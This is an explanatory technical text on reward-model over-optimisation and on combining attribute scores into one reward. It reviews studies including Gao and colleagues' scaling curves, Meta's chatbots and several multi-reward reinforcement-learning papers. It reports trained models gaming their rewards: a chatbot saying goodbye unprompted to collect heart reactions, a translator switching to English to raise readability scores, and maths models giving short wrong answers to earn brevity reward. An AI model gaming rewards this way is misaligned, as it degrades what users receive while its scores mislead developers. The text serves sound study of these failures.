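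The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher quality. If errors of this kind were the only problem, a developer could keep optimising against the score and quality would keep improving, though by less than the score suggested.

When a well-fitted regression scorer selects among familiar responses, the ones it picks should be about as good as it predicts. Training on squared error has already shrunk the spread of its predictions to 0.6 times the spread of true quality, so a gain of 1.77 standard deviations in the score is a predicted gain of 1.06 standard deviations in quality.

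### How quality can fall

Quality falls only if the scorer's errors become larger as the outputs change, or if optimisation seeks out responses with large errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the latter. A model writes one of three responses to a prompt, and the reward combines true quality with a misleading feature:

| Response | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
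|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad but appealing | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the model's ordinary output, score and quality correlate at 0.88, which would look excellent in any accuracy test. The bad response is too rare to lower the correlation much, but it has the highest score. Applying best-of-n to these numbers gives:

| n | Average proxy score | Average quality |
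|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

At first, selection mostly replaces fair responses with good ones. Once n is large enough for the bad response to appear regularly, selection replaces good responses with bad ones, and quality ends up well below where it started. The proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

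### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in 2022. They used a gold reward model in place of human raters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, usually without a KL penalty, and tracked its score from the gold model.

They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score, relative to the start, closely followed these curves:

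- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's faults reduce the gains later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β, with a gain of α² / 4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well.

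Under the best-of-n formula, the gain reaches three-quarters of its maximum at half the distance to the peak, which is a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about n = 1,400, but n = 12 gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses fairly little by stopping well short of it.

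Gao and colleagues attribute much of the initial shortfall to independent errors like those in the bell-curve example, and the later decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, such as unusually long answers.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as size increased. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, since it started with a higher gold score, but that score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

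Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, where reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

These curves are averages, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", which most people would consider the right answer.

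The proxies were pairwise reward models trained on the gold model's choices. An attribute scorer also learns from limited data and scores unfamiliar outputs during optimisation, so it can fail for the same reasons. But the values of α and β, and perhaps the shape of the curves, could differ.

### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Under a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve, they prove a limit on the gain:

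gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The fraction p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, so it reflects how far the data carry over between prompts.

The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those responses could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws increases. If p is 0.01, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000, so ten times as much data raises it by only about a fifth.

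The formula suggests increasing K in proportion to the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of what the data could support, and a larger one adds risk without raising the limit. This rule is useful for scaling up, but it doesn't give a developer a value for K, because nobody knows p in practice.

The researchers tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. This is strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root explained 99.0% and fit slightly better when the researchers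 added noise to the labels. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, the square root gave a significantly better fit.

Aouad and colleagues explain why gains level off better than they explain why quality falls. They show that a policy can come close to the limit by using an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected quality given all the comparisons. In their model, the average score of the responses chosen with such a proxy equals their average quality, so raising one raises the other. A regression scorer is trained to approximate the same kind of average, but the approximation can be poor on unfamiliar outputs. Their experiments also reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

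### Optimising against an attribute scorer

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained language models against the predictions of their 70-billion-parameter attribute scorer. They combined three of its outputs into one score:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

One method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes many small updates to the model. The run was short (64 steps of 128 responses each) and used a KL penalty with β = 0.003.

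They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO) in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained the model on 7,221 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 to prefer the response that people had rated more helpful. In the second, the model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers trained it to prefer the response with the highest predicted score to the one with the lowest. Only PPO and the second stage of DPO optimised the model against the scorer's predictions.

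| Training | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| DPO, human ratings | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, then predicted scores | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |

PPO lowered the TruthfulQA result by 0.040, which is surprising because the score it optimised gives correctness the most weight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted and got worse at multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 contains too few of them. TruthfulQA scores the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, and the scorer never rated answers in this form.

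Drift is the more likely explanation, because the other three measures, which use written responses, stayed level or rose slightly. Over-optimisation would have made the responses worse while their scores rose, and there is no sign of that here. But a shortage of multiple-choice prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the first stage of DPO also used HelpSteer2's prompts and TruthfulQA rose to 0.632. DPO trains directly on the difference between a better and a worse response, which may be closer to what the test measures. The researchers could have settled the question by tracking TruthfulQA and the predicted score throughout the PPO run, and asking people to check the model's written answers to the same questions.

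The two stages of DPO together raised the Arena Hard score by 2.9 points and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.7. Wang and colleagues point out that more than half of Arena Hard consists of difficult coding problems, whereas AlpacaEval has mostly simple requests, where style and the right amount of detail matter more. Training may therefore have improved accuracy but made style somewhat worse. The AlpacaEval drop is 1.9 times its standard error if the two results are independent, so it could also be due to chance.

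Most of both changes came from the first stage, which used human ratings directly. The stage that used predicted scores raised Arena Hard by 0.7 and lowered AlpacaEval by 1.5, both well within the margin of error. These experiments therefore show neither a large benefit from optimising the attribute scores nor the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. The models may have been optimised too little to come near the peak.

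### Optimised models tested on people

Two studies from Meta examined optimised models in public use. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million responses from Meta's chatbot to predict whether users would react to a response with a heart emoji. Like an attribute scorer, the model rates each response on its own and predicts one human reaction.

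Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for the score, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions. The researchers then trained three otherwise identical versions, giving the predicted reaction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on predicted reaction | Change in heart reactions | Change in predicted helpfulness | Responses containing "bye" |
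|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Heart reactions increased, so the scorer still tracked the reaction it predicted, but the conversations got worse. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often reacted to a friendly farewell. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye when the user showed no sign of leaving, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. Both optimised models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

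Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's social apps. They trained pairwise reward models on annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. Before launch, they compared new versions with the previous one using both the main reward model and human evaluators. The reward model scored the new version higher in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, but people preferred it in only 50.2% to 52.5%. The bell-curve calculation predicts this kind of shortfall, though part of it may come from inconsistent human choices, which pull any win rate towards 50%.

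The twelfth version looked like a case of over-optimisation. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. But in a week-long test with randomly assigned users, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% for the previous version. The win rate on prompts from internal testers had also fallen, to 43.7%, which could have served as a warning.

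Nie and colleagues concluded that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The next three versions kept to this limit, and engagement improved again. One failure among eight public releases is weak evidence for an exact threshold, especially because the versions differed in other ways. Engagement is also only a rough measure of quality, since people can spend a long time on something they don't value. Still, this is rare evidence from real users that a large rise in a reward model's score can come with a worse result.

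### Keeping the model close to its starting point

A KL penalty is the usual protection. It limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it restricts good changes as well as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

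A penalty strong enough to prevent a decline in quality can also prevent much of the improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that stopping over-optimisation against a single reward model required a penalty of β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. To choose a better value, a developer has to know roughly where quality peaks, which means having people rate outputs from several points in training.

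### Combining several scorers

Coste and colleagues' main proposal was to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. They trained five on the same data with different random starting points, then compared three ways of combining the scores:

- mean score
- lowest score
- mean score − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets the penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, λ is 0.5:

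| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Flashy | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The mean ranks the flashy response higher even though one model gives it a very low score, while the two cautious rules rank the plain response higher. The lowest score is only meaningful if all the models use the same scale. Attribute scorers trained on the same ratings share a scale more or less automatically, but pairwise models may need adjusting first.

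Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. To imitate disagreement between people, they also ran versions in which 25% of the training labels were wrong. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the combined models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

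Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model, removed the rest with no visible loss of performance. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. This is good evidence for combining the cautious rules with a KL penalty, though it comes from small language models and a simulated judge.

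The penalty doesn't apply when all five models make the same mistake, which is a real risk because they learn from the same ratings.

Scorers that predict a spread of ratings allow a similar penalty without training several models. Where the spread reflects disagreement among people, subtracting it from the score steers the model towards responses that few people dislike. That may be desirable, but it does not protect against an unfamiliar response that the scorer overrates while predicting a narrow spread.

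### Collecting new ratings

The most direct remedy is to have people rate the optimised model's outputs, then retrain the scorer before optimising further. Nie and colleagues' reward models give an idea of how quickly old ratings lose their value. This table gives their accuracy, in percent, on human preferences collected in four successive batches in 2024:

| Latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
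|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

A reward model trained on data up to September did only modestly better than chance on preferences collected a month later. On preferences from live chats, its accuracy was about 50% for every later batch. Retraining with the new data restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches. The language model changed over these months, but new features and new kinds of conversation would also have made the old data less useful. A developer who checked accuracy only on the data up to September would have missed the drop.

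Nie and colleagues also trained the same model on prompts from its latest users instead of older ones, and their measure of active users' engagement was 10.6% higher.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each, the gain becomes:

gain = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

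Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × β × d to the gain, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. This increase offsets the decline but not the initial shortfall, which α represents. The formula assumes that every new proxy has the same α and β and that the distances add up, so it is a rough guide at best.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* and found that over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round. But with some ways of choosing each round's starting model, the model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so new data alone may not correct a model that is already over-optimised. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues add that the gains from retraining shrink over successive rounds.

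A developer with a limited budget can save on training labels more safely than on test labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of responses and trained reward models in several ways. A model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was as accurate as one trained only on pairs where all three agreed. But the benefit of training was clear only on test pairs with full agreement, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. On test pairs with a single label, it rose from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, so a developer could easily have concluded that the training had failed.

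If users had kept giving hearts to the optimised chatbot's friendly farewells, new ratings would not have helped Han and colleagues, because a scorer retrained on those ratings would also have scored farewells highly. To detect this kind of failure, a developer has to ask people a different question, such as whether the conversation ended before they got what they wanted.

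## Combining several attributes into one reward

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single number for each response, so a developer who uses an attribute scorer has to decide how much weight to give each attribute. These weights can affect which response best-of-n selects and which qualities improve during reinforcement learning.

### Fixed weights and thresholds

The simplest rule is to multiply each predicted attribute score by a fixed weight and add up the results. For their PPO run, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. They chose these weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses on RewardBench prompts, so the weights reflect RewardBench's mix of tasks and may not suit a writing assistant.

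An attribute's influence on the total depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 for correctness but only 0.65 for coherence. Raising correctness by one standard deviation adds 0.8 × 1.27, or 1.02 points, to the total. Doing the same for coherence adds 0.45 × 0.65, or 0.29 points, which is less than a third as much even though coherence has more than half the weight of correctness.

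Two reasonable weightings can pick different responses. Suppose two more answers to the bread question get these invented scores. Response C explains the starch fully but in a muddled order, and Response D is clear but leaves out part of the explanation.

| | Response C | Response D |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Correctness | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Coherence | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Total with NVIDIA's weights | 6.30 | 6.18 |
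| Average with equal weights | 3.23 | 3.30 |

C gets the higher reward with NVIDIA's weights, and D gets the higher reward with equal weights. C scores 0.6 higher on correctness and D scores 0.8 higher on coherence, so C's reward is higher whenever correctness has more than 1.33 times the weight of coherence. A reader who wants to check a fact might prefer C, and one who wants a quick explanation might prefer D.

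A threshold prevents this kind of trade. If the developer rejects every response with a predicted correctness below 3.5, D loses however clear it is. But a small prediction error can reverse the result. If the scorer had given D 3.5 for correctness instead of 3.1, D would have passed the threshold and won on the average.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and for very little when a student asks for help with algebra. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes and uses a small network, called a gate, to choose the weights for each prompt:

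score = sum over attributes of weight(prompt) × (predicted attribute − λ × predicted verbosity)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while a full answer scores 0.9 and 0.3. With weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, the refusal gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.48. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the full answer does, 0.84 to 0.28.

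The verbosity term is included because scores on most of the 19 attributes rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed this bias on to the total. The researchers chose a separate λ for each attribute so that its adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. As with ODIN, the correction may not remove the bias among responses to the same prompt.

The researchers first froze an existing pairwise model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer on top of it to predict attribute ratings from eight datasets. They then froze that layer too and trained only the gate, using the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. The ratings had therefore fixed what each attribute meant before people's choices between responses determined the weights.

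ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, counting the optional fifth category at half weight, compared with 83.6 for the pairwise model it started from. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on Chat-Hard and from 86.4% to 97.3% on Reasoning, but fell slightly on Chat. The published comparison includes no version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the gate rather than from the attribute ratings and the extra training data.

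Because the gate's only input is the prompt, a model in training can't write a response that shifts the weights in its own favour, except through its earlier turns in a long conversation. But this design also makes the total harder to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, usually summarises a model's reward as a single direction in its hidden state. For ArmoRM, that direction changes with the prompt, so the library can only approximate an average direction or analyse each attribute separately.

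### Why several attributes might resist gaming

Zhang and colleagues argue that a score combining several attributes is harder to exploit, because a model can't maximise it by improving one attribute and neglecting the rest. For example, a response that gets an undeservedly high score for helpfulness still has to score well on correctness and coherence to get a high total.

If the reward is the lowest attribute score, a high reward means that every attribute scored high. If the reward is the average, this is true only near the top of the scale. When three attributes on a scale from 0 to 4 average 3.9, each must be at least 3.7. When they average 3, the scores could be 4, 4 and 1. A model whose responses average 3 can therefore increase its reward by raising one attribute while another falls.

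Averaging can also help by cancelling errors. If three attribute scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in their average is about 42% smaller than the error in any one score. But an attribute scorer usually calculates every score from the same hidden state, so a misleading response may raise them all at once.

### SMORM's shared network

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea in July 2025 with SMORM, their network that predicts both a preference score, s, and the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Training minimises the sum of the two usual losses:

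loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + sum of (predicted attribute − rating)²

The two parts can use different prompts and responses, so a developer can combine a large set of preferences with a small set of ratings. After training, the developer can score responses with s alone, with the average of the attributes, or with the average of both.

For the main test, the researchers trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork and on the HelpSteer2 ratings of responses that also appeared in those pairs. They then optimised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B-it on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They ran PPO on 20,000 of these prompts without a KL penalty, and best-of-n on 1,000 others with n up to 405. They scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

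SMORM's gold score rose throughout both tests and ended above that of every alternative. But the version that used only the preference score did about as well as the version that averaged that score with the attribute scores. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from training the shared network on ratings, not from requiring responses to do well on several attributes.

The researchers also tested the original argument more directly by training a pairwise model and an attribute scorer separately and combining their scores. The combination worked well under PPO, where its gold score rose steadily, but in best-of-n it did worse than the ordinary pairwise model alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of the attribute scorer. In a related test, a Gemma-2B scorer trained only on HelpSteer2 reached 55.8% on RewardBench, not far above guessing. Training it jointly with 40,000 preference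 pairs raised this to 65.4%, and the same change raised a 7-billion-parameter scorer from 66.0% to 79.9%.

The evidence that SMORM prevents over-optimisation comes from small models, with responses judged automatically rather than by people. With reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter network, even the ordinary pairwise model showed no clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still scored higher. GPT-4o preferred the responses of a model trained with SMORM to those of a model trained with the ordinary pairwise model in 75.7% of 500 comparisons. In that test, however, the reward models had trained on preferences from the same collection as the test prompts.

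The researchers also tracked the five attributes during PPO. Training against the ordinary pairwise model raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while training against SMORM raised all five. These results are consistent with the balanced improvement that the argument predicts. However, SMORM itself produced the attribute scores, so a response that exploited a fault in the shared network could have raised both its preference score and its attribute scores.

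### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem linking SMORM's outputs (average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε) assumes that attribute ratings and preferences are positively correlated overall. This is reasonable for ordinary data, since people tend to choose responses they also rate as helpful and correct.

Much of the conclusion comes from the assumption. The proof replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss, then splits the attribute scores into a part that rises with the preference score and a remainder. The constant c measures the first part and is positive when the correlation is positive. If the correlation is exactly zero, which the stated condition allows, c is zero and a high preference score guarantees nothing about the attribute scores.

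The constant ε covers the largest effect the remainder could have on any response. With invented values of c = 0.5 and ε = 3, the guaranteed minimum for the attribute average is above 0 only if the preference score exceeds 6. The paper doesn't report ε for its trained models. A higher preference score raises only the guaranteed minimum, so a response with a higher score can still have a lower attribute average.

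Above all, the theorem doesn't relate either score to what people would think of the response, so both could still be wrong.

### When the most variable reward dominates

The opposing argument is that adding rewards together can itself cause a model to neglect some of them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show how this happens through differences in spread. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their total rewards:

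advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the summed rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training.

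The researchers' method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Both correlations then become 0.71. NVIDIA's researchers also standardised their combined score before PPO, but standardising the total doesn't change the balance between the attributes.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the two methods on translation from English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a measure of accuracy that its developers trained partly on human ratings, which makes it similar to a scorer with one attribute. The other was a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's translations with those of the original. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the results were:

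| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO.

A faulty reward caused much of this failure. When the researchers added a penalty for text in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO produced such text only 1.2% of the time, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured beforehand on other data, also prevented the problem in the Japanese test. Putting the rewards on a sensible scale seems to be the essential step.

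Standardising within each group exaggerates small differences when a reward hardly varies. If the predicted coherence of every response to a prompt lies between 3.8 and 3.9, those differences influence the combined reward as much as correctness scores that range from 1 to 4, even though many of them may be scorer error. Equal influence can also prevent progress when rewards conflict. In a test that combined a pairwise reward model with a reward for staying near a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score of a Qwen model. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one objective matters more, and leave a weighted version to future work.

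### When the easiest reward wins

Equal scales don't help if one reward is simply easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a model that can choose between an easy behaviour and a hard one. The easy behaviour always earns a secondary reward, such as one for brevity, and is correct with probability η. The hard behaviour earns the secondary reward with probability η, and is correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. If the total is a plain sum, the easy behaviour leads on average by:

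(1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard behaviour is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10%. Their average totals are 1.01 and 1.10, so the easy behaviour scores higher even though it is usually wrong. The researchers prove that GRPO's average updates then lead to the easy behaviour from any starting point.

Their experiments used rewards calculated by programs, with no learned attribute scorers. In one, a model earned a reward for a correct answer to a maths problem and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. This table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with accuracy as the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

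| How the rewards were combined | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.581 | 175 |

Most of the methods taught the model to guess an answer without working it out. Reducing the weight on brevity didn't help. This can happen because, when every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in brevity, and dividing by the group's standard deviation restores that difference to full size however small the weight. The same weights can also work for one model and fail for another. When the second reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserved accuracy in a 4-billion-parameter model but not in a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

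The failure of the "lower of the two" rule is a serious problem for the claim that requiring success on every attribute prevents gaming. A long, correct solution earned nothing under this rule, so the model probably had little reason to learn to solve problems before it learned to be brief. Trust-anchored gating, the researchers' own method, gives partial credit for correctness alone:

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

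With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. The model kept most of its accuracy and shortened its solutions by 44%. The researchers chose the reward that controls the gate by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changed the model least. In every test, this was correctness. A developer who already knows which attribute matters most could skip this step.

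### The same test with learned attribute scores

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested both programmed rewards and learned attribute scores. Their method changes the weights during training:

weight ∝ shortfall × volatility × lack of progress

An attribute gains weight if its average is below that of the others, if its scores vary a lot, or if it has stopped improving. The researchers compared this with equal weights in three settings. These are the results for Qwen3-4B under GRPO, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

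| Rewards in the total | Measure | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, format, length | Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Answer correctness, citations | Correctness | 37.1 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness, coherence | Correctness | 55.3 | 77.2 | 77.9 |

In the maths test with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 within five training steps while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Short, neatly formatted wrong answers earned two of the three rewards. Accuracy also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO, it was 54.3% with equal weights, much closer to the model's starting accuracy, and 57.8% with adaptive weights.

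Adaptive weights did not improve every measure. The maths model scored 70.2 on format with adaptive weights and 94.4 with equal weights, and the equal-weight model had the higher average across the three measures. That model did what it was rewarded for, but its result counts as a failure because accuracy matters more than format and the equal weights didn't reflect this.

Only the experiment in the last row used a learned attribute scorer, and equal weights did not lead to any attribute being neglected. ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence all rose substantially, and adaptive weights added less than a point to their average. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlation between the three scores. But ArmoRM also scored the responses in the final test, so the result shows only that training raised the scores it was meant to raise. People might not have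 found the responses better, or might have noticed a fault that ArmoRM's scores did not reflect.

### When each argument applies

Adding attributes to a reward makes it harder to game if each scorer is accurate enough to add information and the scorers make different mistakes. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scorers tend to make similar mistakes because the human ratings for the two attributes are nearly the same. Training is unlikely to raise one score without the other, but using both protects against gaming little better than using one.

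Summing attribute scores is riskier when one attribute is easy to raise, varies more than the others or conflicts with the main goal. Humour could be such an attribute, since a model can add a joke to almost any response. None of these reinforcement learning experiments included a predicted humour or creativity score, so this is an inference from the results for brevity, format and readability.

Standardising the attributes can correct an unequal spread, and a gate on correctness can stop a model from earning credit for style alone, but neither corrects errors in the scores. Li and colleagues' gate used programs to check the answers. A gate that relied on predicted correctness would also reward any wrong answer that the scorer rated as correct.
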